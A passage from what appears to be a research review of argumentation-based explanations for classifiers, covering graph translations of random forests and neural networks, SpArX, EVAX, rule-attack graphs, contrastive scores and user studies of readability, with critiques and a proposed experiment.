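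Potyka and colleagues prove that if a labelling accepts a class, the forest outputs that class for the inputs the labelling represents. They also prove that if the forest reaches a decision on an input, some labelling represents that input. Inputs that fall in the same ranges share a labelling because they follow the same path through every tree. Our Titanic forest therefore has six labellings, one for each combination of sex and ticket class.

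Their example is a forest of two trees that diagnoses patients from their age and three symptoms, A, B and C. The first tree votes "positive" if A or B is present. For patients aged 35 or under, the second tree votes "positive" if B is present and "negative" otherwise. These younger patients therefore fall into four cases, depending on whether A and B are each present.

| Which of A and B are present | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Class accepted by the labelling |
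|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | positive | positive | positive |
| Only B | positive | positive | positive |
| Only A | positive | negative | no labelling |
| Neither | negative | negative | negative |

When only A is present, each class has one accepted supporter and one accepted attacker, so no class can be labelled *in* or *out*. The forest also has a tie and outputs no class, so the absence of a labelling is correct.

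The proofs have a gap when there are three or more classes, because they assume that the winning class has more than half the votes. Suppose ten trees split their votes 4, 3 and 3. The forest outputs the class with four votes, but in the graph this class has four accepted supporters and six accepted attackers, so it is *out*.

The translation also assumes that each tree casts one vote. Some software, including scikit-learn, averages the trees' probabilities instead, which can change the predicted class.

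### Sufficient and necessary reasons

Because the graph matches the forest, what we learn about the graph also applies to the classifier. A set of arguments is a sufficient reason for a class if every labelling that accepts the set also accepts the class. It is a necessary reason if every labelling that accepts the class also accepts the set.

In the two-tree example, "B is present" and "aged 35 or under" together are a sufficient reason for "positive", and we cannot drop either one. "A is absent" is a necessary reason for "negative" because if A were present, the first tree would vote "positive", and "negative" could at best tie.

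In our Titanic forest, "third class" alone is a sufficient reason for "died". This explains the third-class woman's output better than her SHAP values, which assign +0.13 to her sex even though changing it would not have changed the output. "Female" is a necessary reason for "survived", but no single ticket class is, because the output can be "survived" in either first or second class.

Finding such reasons can be slow for a large forest. Even deciding whether there is an input on which the trees' votes tie is NP-complete, and this holds even if every feature is yes/no and no tree has more than four leaves. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a forest. For each condition in the puzzle, the forest has one tree that votes 1 if the condition holds and one single-leaf tree that always votes 0. The votes tie exactly when all the conditions hold, so a fast method for finding ties would also solve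 the puzzles quickly. Counting the tied inputs is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the puzzle's solutions.

Potyka and colleagues therefore estimate the answers by sampling. Their program draws combinations of feature ranges at random, runs the forest on them and discards the ties. A reason is 0.9-sufficient, for example, if 90% of the labellings that accept it also accept the class, and 0.9-necessary if 90% of the labellings that accept the class also accept the reason. Drawing 10,000 samples took about 50 seconds on a laptop.

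These percentages count possible inputs rather than people. "Female" is 0.67-sufficient for "survived" in our forest because the forest gives that output for women in two of the three ticket classes. But it outputs "survived" for only 54% of the women on the ship, since many of them travelled third class.

This affects the paper's most striking result. In a forest that separates poisonous from edible mushrooms, a foul odour was 0.99-sufficient for "poisonous", and the absence of a foul odour was 0.98-necessary for "edible". Only 1,380 of the 10,000 samples were classified as edible, so about 86% of the decided samples were "poisonous" before taking odour into account. In the real dataset, about half the mushrooms are edible. The program also treats each odour as a separate yes/no feature, so a sampled mushroom can smell foul and of almonds at once.

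Some of the reasons are also too narrow to be useful. On the diabetes data, a family history score between 1.180 and 1.181 was 0.93-sufficient for a positive diagnosis, based on 44 samples. A program that tests this many narrow ranges will find some that pass the 0.9 threshold by luck.

### Neural networks as weighted graphs

In a multi-layer perceptron, each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds them up with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function φ. Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2023), in *SpArX*, turn each neuron into an argument, each positive weight into a support and each negative weight into an attack. An argument's starting score is φ(bias), and its final strength is

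strength = φ(φ⁻¹(starting score) + Σ weight × strength of the supporter or attacker).

In the input layer, the starting scores are the input values. Since φ⁻¹ undoes φ, the formula repeats the network's own calculation, so every argument's strength equals its neuron's output.

Ayoobi and colleagues also state this result for ReLU, a popular activation function that replaces negative numbers with 0, but the result fails if a bias is negative. For example, with a bias of −1 and a weighted input of 3, the neuron outputs 2. The argument's strength is 3, because ReLU changes the starting score from −1 to 0. Storing the bias itself as the starting score would fix this.

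The exact graph is as large as the network, so it explains little to a reader. SpArX therefore merges neurons in the same layer that give similar outputs across the dataset. Each merged neuron gets the average bias of its members. The weight between two merged neurons is the sum of the weights from all members of the first, averaged over the members of the second.

For example, Ayoobi and colleagues trained a network with four hidden neurons on the XOR function of A and B and got these outputs.

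| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only B | 1.7 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Only A | 0 | 2.3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons 1 and 3 respond only to "B without A", so SpArX merges them into one argument that B supports and A attacks. It merges neurons 2 and 4 into the opposite argument, "A without B". Both merged arguments support the output. The naive graph for XOR had no links, but this graph has a middle layer with an argument for each combination.

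### How faithful the merged network is

SpArX can make one graph for all inputs or a local graph for one input. The local version gives more weight to inputs similar to the one being explained, as LIME does. Ayoobi and colleagues compared the local version with LIME on networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. They measured the squared difference between the explanation's outputs and the network's, so lower is better.

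| Method | Iris flowers | Breast cancer | Reoffending (COMPAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.321 | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| SpArX, 60% fewer neurons | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| SpArX, 80% fewer neurons | 0.071 | 0.016 | 0.008 |

For networks with up to five hidden layers of 500 neurons, trained on a larger dataset about forest cover, LIME's error ranged from 0.24 to 0.37, while SpArX's stayed below 0.01 with 80% fewer neurons. On the largest network, SpArX took an average of 3.3 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.16 seconds for LIME.

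These differences are large, but the explanations are not the same size. LIME needs only four weights to explain a class in the iris data, one for each measurement. SpArX with 80% fewer neurons has ten arguments in each hidden layer and up to 170 links, so we would expect it to fit better. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of weights, or compare SpArX with a stand-in tree of similar size. The study did not include SHAP.

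The other baseline was Hessian Aware Pruning, which removes the parameters that a network is least sensitive to. Ayoobi and colleagues also compared the hidden neurons' outputs before and after compression, using the global version of SpArX. At 80% compression on the cancer data, the total error was 2.3 for SpArX and 116.2 for pruning. Networks are usually trained further after pruning, but the researchers skipped this step because they wanted to explain the original network.

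Ayoobi and colleagues also show a heavily merged graph, from a network that predicts whether a person will reoffend within two years. Its 20 hidden neurons are reduced to three. One of the three arguments supports "reoffends" and has a single supporter, the feature "is_violent_recid". They check the data and find that everyone with this feature did reoffend. But the name suggests that the feature records the same reoffending that the network is meant to predict. If so, the graph is useful because it reveals a serious mistake in the training data.

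### What merging does to the explanation

A merged network can give similar outputs and still misrepresent which parts of the original mattered. Peacock, Mansi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, scored the influence of each argument and link on the output before and after merging. They averaged the original scores within each group of neurons to compare the two graphs. The table gives the share of the ten highest-scoring arguments or links that stayed in the top ten.

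| Dataset | Arguments, 20% merging | Arguments, 80% merging | Links, 20% merging | Links, 80% merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 58% | 73% | 28% | 39% |
| Diabetes | 82% | 59% | 25% | 49% |
| Cancer | 78% | 60% | 27% | 28% |
| COMPAS | 88% | 60% | 31% | 62% |

Even light merging removes most of the important links, though it keeps most of the important arguments. This is a problem for an argumentative explanation, which relies on the links to show what supports or attacks what.

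The values in the last column rise partly because the graphs get smaller. If a diabetes network with one layer of ten hidden neurons shrinks to two hidden neurons, it has at most 20 links. Two random sets of ten links would then overlap by at least half on average, so 49% would be no better than chance.

The overall rankings of the links are harder to interpret. Peacock and colleagues report correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9 between the scores before and after merging, but also an average change in rank of about 30%. Two random rankings would differ by about 33%, so by the second measure the rankings seem to barely agree. Peacock and colleagues acknowledge that the two results seem to conflict. They also used much smaller networks for the links than for the arguments, because link scores take so long to compute, so the two halves of the table are not directly comparable.

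They also tried to work out how the link weights would have to change to give a different output. They solved this for the merged network and spread each new weight evenly over the original links. The resulting weights gave the desired output in only 2% to 21% of cases, but they were more useful as a starting point for a search on the original network. With 90% merging, starting from these weights reduced the average computing time by 43% to 87% for networks with at least 500 links.

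### Graphs that imitate the classifier

A stand-in graph needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any classifier. *Everyday Argumentative Explanations for AI* (van Lente, 2022) presents EVAX, a method that builds one such graph for each prediction.

1. For each feature value and class, calculate the share of training cases with that value to which the classifier gives that class. This share is the strength of an argument from the value to the class.
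2. Select the arguments whose feature values match the record, up to the 20 strongest by default.
3. Let an argument attack another if it has a different class and is at least as strong.
4. Compute the grounded extension and output the class its members argue for.

Van Lente tested EVAX on four datasets, using four kinds of classifier on each. The table shows how often EVAX gave the same class as the classifier on test records.

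| Dataset | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Mushroom | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Iris | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Wine | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

The average fidelity was 0.95, and each run took less than 20 seconds. Van Lente found that a single argument was always enough to keep the same prediction, and took this as a sign that EVAX can give small explanations without losing faithfulness.

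I think this result reveals a weakness in EVAX. Unless there is a tie, it always predicts the class favoured by the single strongest feature value. The argument from that value defeats every argument for another class, and nothing can attack it, so the grounded extension contains every selected argument for its class. The attacks between the other arguments make no difference.

We can see the effect by applying EVAX to the sex-and-ticket classifier, using all 891 passengers to calculate the strengths.

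| Feature value | Strength for "survived" | Strength for "died" |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Male | 0 | 1 |
| First class | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Second class | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Third class | 0 | 1 |

For a woman in first class, the strongest argument is "first class, therefore died", with a strength of 0.56, slightly stronger than "female, therefore survived". EVAX would therefore predict "died", although the classifier outputs "survived". The same happens for women in second class, so EVAX would predict "died" for everyone. That matches 81% of this classifier's outputs but misses every "survived", whereas even the one-split tree matches 84%.

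High fidelity on the income data could hide a similar problem. About three quarters of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less. The four classifiers were right for 72% to 78% of people, roughly what we would get by always predicting the lower income. Measuring fidelity separately for each class would show whether EVAX also reproduces the rarer output. The iris and wine figures come from about 30 and 36 test records, so one record changes each figure by about three percentage points.

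### Rules that attack each other

Vilone and Longo (2022), in *A Global Model-Agnostic XAI method*, use rules with several conditions, which can represent combinations such as "woman in first class". They trained neural networks on five datasets with 12,330 to 119,385 records each, then built one graph per network.

1. Remove features that the network can do without.
2. Group the records by the network's output and find dense clusters within each group.
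3. Turn each cluster into a rule. Its conditions are the lowest and highest value of each remaining feature in the cluster, and its conclusion is the network's output.
4. Add attacks between conflicting rules, with a weight for each direction.
5. For a new record, rank the rules that apply to it and output the conclusion of the highest-ranked one.

The ranking comes from the categoriser semantics. A rule with no attackers scores 1, and any other rule scores 1 / (1 + the sum of its attackers' scores). A rule whose only attacker is unattacked therefore scores 0.5. If several rules tie for first place, the conclusion with the most rules among them wins.

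Vilone and Longo evaluate the results with eight measures.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of records to which at least one rule applies |
| Correctness | Share of records that the rules classify correctly |
| Fidelity | Share of records on which the rules and the network agree |
| Robustness | Share of slightly altered records for which the predictions stay the same |
| Number of rules | Size of the rule set |
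| Average rule length | Mean number of conditions per rule |
| Fraction of classes | Share of the classes that at least one rule predicts |
| Fraction overlap | How much pairs of rules overlap |

"Correctness" here refers to the true labels and "completeness" to coverage, so neither is the property that Potyka and colleagues prove for random forests.

The evaluation suggested a trade-off, with larger rule sets scoring better on the other measures. This matters when comparing argumentation graphs with decision trees, as *Evaluating Argumentation Graphs as Global Explainable Surrogate Models for Dense Neural Networks* (Vilone and Longo, 2025) does. A graph with many rules could beat a small tree just because of its size, so the two should be about equally large.

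By construction, a decision tree's leaves cover every possible input and never overlap, while rules from clusters can leave gaps or contradict each other. Argumentation is a sensible way to resolve these contradictions, but a tree has none to resolve. The argumentation graph justifies its added complexity only if it has higher fidelity than a tree of the same size, or if people find its rules easier to use.

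As with LIME, a good match between the graph's predictions and the classifier's would not prove that the graph uses the classifier's reasons. Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Alonso Moral point out in *Beyond Prediction Similarity* that traditional fidelity measures compare only the final predictions.

### Scores for arguments, and for differences

In a quantitative framework, final strengths show which class wins, but attribution scores are needed to show how much each argument contributed. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) considers three ways to score an argument's influence on a class.

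- The removal score is the change in the class's strength when we delete the argument.
- The gradient score is the rate at which the class's strength changes when we slightly raise the argument's starting score.
- The Shapley score is the average change when we add the argument to each possible selection of the other arguments, with the same weights as in SHAP.

These scores explain one class at a time. To answer "why P rather than Q?", Yin and colleagues subtract an argument's score for Q from its score for P.

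In one example, a graph classifies an animal that has stripes and eats plants. Both facts support "zebra", while eating plants supports "horse" and having stripes attacks it. All arguments start with a strength of 0.5, and the final strengths are 0.875 for "zebra" and 0.5 for "horse". We can work out the Shapley scores by hand.

| Argument | Score for "zebra" | Score for "horse" | Zebra rather than horse |
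|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | +0.19 | −0.25 | +0.44 |
| Herbivore | +0.19 | +0.25 | −0.06 |

The scores for "zebra" alone make the two facts look equally important. The last column correctly shows that the stripes matter more, and its total of about 0.375 equals the difference in strength.

The −0.06 is less intuitive, because horses and zebras both eat plants. It arises because the strength formula gives a second supporter less effect than the first. "Zebra" is already supported by "stripes", so "herbivore" adds less to "zebra" than to "horse". The score accurately describes the graph, but a reader could easily mistake it for a fact about zebras.

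Yin and colleagues also tested whether contrastive scores can reveal bias. They took 5,278 records from COMPAS and raised the risk label of about 70% of the African-American people in the low and medium categories. They trained a neural network on the altered data and translated it into a graph. For 141 people whom the network correctly labelled "medium", changing only their race switched the output to "low". Race's average importance rank among the eight features was 5.16 with ordinary gradient scores and 2.62 with contrastive scores.

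This is a real improvement, but the test favours the method. All 141 cases involve a switch from "medium" to "low" when race changes, and the contrastive score compares exactly these two classes. The researchers also found the cases by changing the race and rerunning the network, which reveals the bias more directly than either score. Testing the method on an unbiased network would show how often it reports bias that isn't there.

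When a classifier has two outputs whose probabilities add up to 1, the contrast adds no information. Whatever raises "survived" lowers "died" by the same amount, so the contrastive score is twice the ordinary one.

Removal and Shapley scores can also depend on how the network represents a feature. Suppose one input is 1 for men and 0 for women. A woman's input contributes 0 to the next layer, so deleting it changes nothing and her sex gets a score of 0, however much the network relies on it. SHAP avoids this by comparing her with other passengers instead of deleting an input.

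### Which methods keep extensions

None of these methods uses semi-stable extensions, and most do not use extensions at all.

| Method | Form of the explanation | Match with the classifier | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-forest translation | Accepted arguments | Exact with two classes | Reasons are hard to compute for large forests |
| Neural-network translation | Strengths | Exact with an invertible activation function | The graph is as large as the network |
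| SpArX | Strengths | Approximate | Merging changes which links matter |
| EVAX | Grounded extension | 0.86 to 1.00 in tests | One feature value decides the class |
| Vilone and Longo's graphs | Ranking of rules | Better with more rules | Good scores need large rule sets |

EVAX is the only one of these methods that produces an extension in Dung's sense, but the extension adds little to its strongest argument. The random-forest translation still accepts and rejects arguments, and with two classes its results provably match the classifier. It is therefore the closest to what we wanted from the Titanic graph, though its accepted sets can contain conflicts.

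The forest translation works because every tree has one vote, so counting accepted arguments is enough. Many other classifiers add up contributions of different sizes. A boosted ensemble, for example, adds a number from each tree, and one large number can outweigh several small ones. A graph with only *in* and *out* labels cannot reproduce that sum without extra structure, so numerical strengths suit these models better.

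## Testing readability by size and with people

"Readable" can mean that an explanation is short, that people use it correctly, or that they like and trust it. An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another, so each needs its own test.

### Short, usable or well liked

Size is the easiest to measure because a program can count arguments, links, conditions or words. To measure correct use, we have to give people a task, such as predicting the classifier's output for a new passenger, naming a change that would alter the output, or deciding whether an output is a mistake. We can measure liking and trust by asking people for ratings.

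A short explanation can be hard to use. The extension {female, first class, survived} has only three members, but it doesn't help anyone predict the output for a woman in third class. The tree path "female, third class: 50%" is longer than "female: 74%", but it describes her much better.

People can also like an explanation that misleads them. If we explained the sex-only classifier's output for a first-class woman by citing her sex and ticket class, most readers would find the explanation sensible, but they would wrongly expect a third-class ticket to make "survived" less likely.

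*Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2022) calls an explanation plausible if it agrees with human judgement. If a classifier has learned something it shouldn't have, a faithful explanation ought to look implausible, so a low plausibility rating could then be a sign that the explanation is faithful.

### Counting arguments and attacks

The most direct comparison of size is between decision trees and argument graphs that give the same outputs. In *A novel structured argumentation framework for improved explainability of classification tasks*, Rizzo and Longo (2023) convert a tree into an "extended argumentative decision graph". Each argument in the graph has one or more conditions, joined by "and" or "or", and usually a predicted class. Only arguments whose conditions hold for the record being classified are used, and attacks settle the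 conflicts between them.

In this format, the sex-and-ticket classifier needs only three arguments:

- Male → died
- Third class → died
- First or second class → survived

It also needs one attack, from "male → died" to "first or second class → survived". Both arguments apply to a man in first class, and the attack defeats the one for survival. The random-forest translation of the same classifier had 14 arguments and 33 links.

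The conversion turns each branch of the tree into an argument, then shrinks the graph. If two arguments have the same class, attackers and targets, the algorithm merges them and joins their conditions with "or". If an argument predicts no class, the algorithm can delete it and add the opposite of its condition to every argument it attacked. Both steps remove arguments and attacks, but they can make the remaining arguments longer.

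Rizzo and Longo tested this on four public datasets, with 100 runs on each. The table gives the midpoints of their reported ranges. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each class. The tree and the graph always have the same accuracy because they give the same outputs.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Nodes in tree | Arguments in graph | Attacks in graph | Conditions per argument |
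|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.94 | 0.94 | 27 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| Census income | 0.84 | 0.73 | 27 | 8.7 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| Bank marketing | 0.90 | 0.65 | 15 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Heart attack complications | 0.80 | 0.61 | 15 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The graphs have fewer arguments than the trees have nodes, but the arguments are longer. A tree with 27 nodes contains 13 tests, while the cars graph contains roughly 23 conditions. If we count tests and conditions instead of nodes and arguments, the tree is smaller on the first three datasets, and the graph is smaller only on the heart data.

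Some of the reduction also doesn't come from argumentation. The algorithm merges neighbouring branches that lead to the same class, which would shrink the tree too, but the comparison seems to use tree sizes measured before this step.

Rizzo and Longo don't consider the size comparison decisive, and they leave user studies to future work. They think the graph's main advantage is flexibility, because a person can add an argument or an attack without fitting it into a tree.

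The improvement over an earlier method of building such graphs is clearer. On the census data, the new method reaches similar accuracy with about 9 arguments and 7 attacks, compared with 21 arguments and 78 attacks for the earlier one.

The flattened graphs from the data-built methods are much larger, with 57 to 265 attacks, but readers don't normally see these attacks. Salgado and colleagues present each extension as a list of eight or nine arguments with a short interpretation, and Arg-XAI presents an explanation tree. These explanations look small, but checking them still requires the large graph.

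We should report both how much of an explanation a reader sees and how much they would need to check. Rule counts like those in Vilone and Longo's comparison measure only the amount to check. For Rizzo and Longo's graphs, the two amounts are the same, and a patient reader could work out the output by hand.

### Do people accept the arguments that the rules accept?

An extension is more convincing if readers agree that its arguments should be accepted. Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, tested how well several semantics, including semi-stable semantics, predict people's judgements.

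Sixty-one undergraduates imagined searching for treasure on an island where some of the inhabitants lie. Each argument reported what one islander said, and an attack meant that one islander called another untrustworthy. The invented setting kept the students from relying on what they already knew. Each student judged six of the 12 frameworks, which had three to eight arguments each. Students saw the arguments both as text and as a graph. They marked each argument "accept", "reject" or "undecided", discussed it in a small group, and then gave a final answer alone.

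A semantics can produce several extensions, so the researchers combined them into one prediction per argument. They predicted "accept" if every extension contained the argument, "reject" if every extension attacked it, and "undecided" otherwise. The table shows how often these predictions matched the final answers for four of the six semantics they compared.

| Semantics | All 61 students | 27 students with a more demanding strategy |
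|---|---|---|
| CF2 | 75.5% | 79.8% |
| Grounded | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| Semi-stable | 62.8% | 65.8% |

All four did better than the 33% we would expect from guessing, but the semi-stable rule came last among them.

Unlike the other three, CF2 doesn't require a set to defend its members. It divides the graph into groups of arguments that can reach each other through attacks, then chooses from each group a conflict-free set that cannot be enlarged. Suppose three witnesses each accuse the next in a ring, all three contradict a fourth, and the fourth contradicts a fifth. CF2 can accept any one witness from the ring, so it always rejects the fourth and accepts the fifth. The semi-stable rule leaves all five undecided.

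The grounded rule did well because it left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, and many students ticked "undecided" whenever they had some reason for doubt. In a 2010 study by Rahwan and colleagues, the preferred rule had predicted people's judgements better than the grounded rule on a simpler framework with four arguments. Cramer and Guillaume suggest that their harder graphs led more people to use this easy strategy. If so, we shouldn't expect readers to work through a graph with 18 or 26 arguments.

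This is weaker evidence against semi-stable explanations than it may seem. The researchers chose frameworks on which the semantics disagree, but the semantics often agree. In our six-argument Titanic graph, all four semantics leave every argument undecided under this scoring. The students also judged arguments one at a time and never saw an extension, so the study didn't test whether people can understand one.

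Cramer and van der Torre (2019), in *SCF2*, give a more theoretical reason to doubt that the semi-stable rule matches human judgement. They judge whether a semantics fits what people consider rational by several principles, including these two:

- A new argument should change our view of the old ones only if it attacks one of them.
- Removing an argument that every extension attacks should make no difference.

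The semi-stable rule breaks both. If "survived" and "died" attack each other, each forms a semi-stable extension. If we then add an argument x that attacks itself and that "survived" also attacks, {survived} has a larger range than {died} and becomes the only semi-stable extension. Adding x changes the outcome, although x can never be accepted and attacks neither "survived" nor "died".

This could happen in practice because flattening can create self-attacking arguments. A reader who saw only the extension for "survived" could not notice it. The preferred rule would still give both extensions.

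### Argument graphs against SHAP and LIME

*Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) compares an argument graph with SHAP and LIME using people's ratings. The graph explains a neural network that sorts news articles into four topics. In the graph, words support or attack the network's filters, which respond to short phrases, and the filters support or attack the predicted topic.

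One of these graphs had 73 arguments, so the researchers showed only the three strongest supporters and three strongest attackers of the prediction. Each filter appeared as a cloud of the phrases that activated it most, and clicking the cloud showed which words in the article supported or attacked the filter.

They recruited 72 people online and first tested whether they understood the parts of the graph.

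| Task | Success rate | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the phrase that fits a filter's word cloud | 65.5% | 25% |
| Choose the word that supports a filter over one that attacks it | 85% | 50% |
| Predict the topic from the strongest supporter and attacker, without the article | over 80% | 25% |

The last task is a good test of correct use, and the result is encouraging. But the researchers used only articles that the network classified with more than 95% confidence. These are probably the easiest to explain, like the first-class women in the Titanic data.

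Participants rated the argument graph, SHAP and LIME on how easy each explanation was to understand, how much insight it gave into the network, and how much trust it inspired. The argument graph scored significantly higher than the other two on insight. It also scored higher than SHAP on trust, but the difference from LIME was not significant.

Fewer than 12% of the participants said they had expertise in machine learning, so most couldn't judge whether the insight was real. The argument graph is the only one of the three formats that shows anything from inside the network, so a higher score for insight is unsurprising. Albini and colleagues did not run the prediction task with SHAP or LIME, so we don't know which format people would have done best with.

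### More plausible, but no more useful

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested both plausibility and usefulness, and got different results. Their classifier adds up weights for patterns of words. In one example, it labels the sentence "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant" positive with a probability of 0.57.

| Pattern | Weight |
|---|---|
| A positive word ("better") | +1.2 |
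| "Hot sausages" | +0.5 |
| "Nothing" | −0.4 |
| "Nothing" followed by a positive word | −0.9 |
| Constant | −0.1 |

The phrase "nothing better" matches three of the patterns, and their weights almost cancel out, but a plain list of weights makes "better" look like the main reason.

The argumentative method, AXPLR, takes this into account. In one version, general patterns support or attack the more specific patterns that contain them. The pattern "nothing" followed by a positive word starts with a strength of 0.9 against the positive label. "Nothing" supports this pattern with 0.4 and "a positive word" attacks it with 1.2, which leaves it at 0.1 against. The explanation then lists "hot sausages" at +0.5 and "nothing better" at −0.1. With the constant, these still add up to 0.3, so the method regroups the reasons without changing the prediction.

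To test plausibility, the researchers asked people online whether patterns and phrases from 500 clothing reviews were signs of a positive or a negative review. Five people answered each question. For the phrases, the ratings correlated at 0.53 with the plain weights and at 0.63 or 0.69 with AXPLR's scores, depending on the version. A similar test on spam messages was inconclusive because the raters hardly agreed.

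In a test of the explanations' usefulness, 100 people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each person judged ten reviews, studied ten others with explanations and correct answers, then judged the original ten again, first without explanations and then with them. The participants were divided into groups of 25, and each group saw a different kind of explanation. One group's explanations came from a different classifier, which used single words. The table shows the average scores out of ten.

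| Explanation | Before | After studying | With explanations | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights | 5.7 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 9.4 |
| Pattern weights | 5.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| AXPLR, top level only | 5.4 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| AXPLR, expandable | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 8.2 |

Explanations helped while they were on the screen, but studying them beforehand did not help. The four kinds of explanation did not differ significantly. With 25 people per group and scores this varied, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 points or more, so the four may still differ in usefulness, but a large advantage for AXPLR is unlikely.

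Even with explanations, only 26 of the 100 people did at least as well as the classifier, whose predictions the researchers had hidden. One participant who scored 8 described a fake review as one with "more red than green", referring to the highlighted words. Counting the words of each colour is a good way to guess the classifier's output, but it requires no understanding of the reasons for that output. The higher scores may therefore come partly from explanations revealing the output.

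Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that plausibility may not matter for this task, because people can apply a useful pattern without knowing why it works. They expect plausibility to matter more when someone has to decide whether to trust a prediction.

### What doctors made of argumentative texts

In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues asked eight physicians at two German hospitals to rate explanations for ten real cases of sudden loss of consciousness. Each patient had had an epileptic seizure, a fainting episode or a psychogenic seizure, which looks like epilepsy but has psychological causes.

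The doctors first gave their own diagnosis and reasons, then rated three short texts.

- An attribution text gave two facts in favour of the diagnosis.
- A counterfactual text described what would have to be different for each of the other two diagnoses.
- An exclusion text gave two facts against each of the other diagnoses.

The attribution texts got the best ratings for being comprehensible, plausible and complete. But most of the doctors said they would not use any of the three to explain a case to a colleague.

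The low ratings for exclusion are relevant to argumentation because these texts most resemble an extension, which defends one outcome by defeating the arguments for the others. The doctors often ruled out other diagnoses in their own explanations too, and they also described cases as typical of a condition, which none of the three texts did.

In interviews, the doctors said they were not told how reliable the explanations were or how certain the prediction was. They also disliked getting the same kinds of text for simple and ambiguous cases alike. Some wanted more information, such as graphics or statistics, while others worried about having too much to take in.

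The study has only eight participants, and its texts came from templates rather than from a graph of attacks and supports. The researchers filled the attribution template with LIME's two most important features, but replaced any feature that medical experts had not listed as relevant to the diagnosis. This probably made the texts more plausible but less faithful to the model, because the doctors would not have seen any medically irrelevant feature it relied on.

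The study also couldn't show whether explanations improve diagnoses, because in eight of the ten cases all the doctors had chosen the correct diagnosis before they saw any explanation.

Liedeker and colleagues mention a study by Grando and colleagues in which clinicians sometimes preferred fewer explanations, and text over graphics. So even when a method computes a graph, a few sentences may be a better way to present its results.

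### Evidence for and against each option

Under the proposal by Yin and colleagues, the system would rank the options and show the reader the evidence for and against each, instead of recommending one answer and defending it. For the third-class woman, the output would look as follows.

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Survived | Female | Third class |
| Died | Third class | Female |

The second row only repeats the first with the columns swapped, so this format adds little when there are two outcomes. It would be more useful for three diagnoses, where evidence against one does not necessarily show which of the other two is more likely.

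Yin and colleagues also list principles that a good ranking should satisfy. For example, if two options have equal evidence against them, the one with additional supporting evidence must not rank lower than the other. Users should be able to challenge the evidence, its weight or the ranking itself.

This is a position paper, and its main claim about people still needs testing. A study should test whether people catch more of the system's mistakes when they see evidence for every option than when they see a recommendation with its reasons.

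There also seems to be no published user study of semi-stable explanations of a classifier. The studies above test either people's judgements about attacks or other kinds of argumentative explanation, and none includes a pruned decision tree.

### A small study of the four formats

A direct comparison would need one classifier and five groups of people. Four groups would see the same records and outputs, each with one type of explanation (an argument graph, SHAP, LIME or a pruned decision tree). The fifth would see the records and outputs without explanations.

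The Titanic would be a poor choice of subject because many people know about "women and children first". An invented task, such as granting fishing permits on an imaginary island, would make it harder to guess the answers from general knowledge. Each applicant could have six facts, such as age group, village and type of boat.

To test the format rather than the source of the information, the researchers should build both the graph and the tree from the classifier's outputs and check the fidelity of each before showing it to anyone. All explanations should have the same limit on the number of facts they mention. The researchers should also decide in advance that if no extension fits an applicant, the graph group will see a list of arguments for and against the output.

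In the first part, participants would study 12 applicants and the classifier's output for each, then predict the outputs for ten new applicants. They would not see explanations for the new applicants, because signs or colours could give the answers away. The classifier should grant a permit to five of the ten, so that giving the same answer every time scores only 50%. Half of the new applicants should have facts that support different outputs, as the third-class woman does.

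The second part would test whether people notice the classifier's mistakes. The classifier would have learned a bad shortcut, such as favouring applicants from one village. Participants would learn the island's official rules, then read ten outputs with their explanations and accept or overrule each output. Four of the outputs would be wrong. The researchers should count the wrong outputs that people overrule separately from the right ones they accept, since someone who overrules everything would catch every mistake. They should also ask participants which fact the classifier was wrong to use.

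Participants would rate clarity and trust last, so that these ratings don't influence their other answers. The researchers should also record how long each task takes.

If scores vary as much as in the hotel study, 30 people per group (150 in total) would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 points out of ten in the prediction task. This accounts for comparing the graph with each of the other three formats. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 70 people per group.

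The researchers should decide beforehand what would count as failure. I would count the graph as a failure if people shown it predicted the classifier's new outputs no better than people given no explanation, however highly people rated it.
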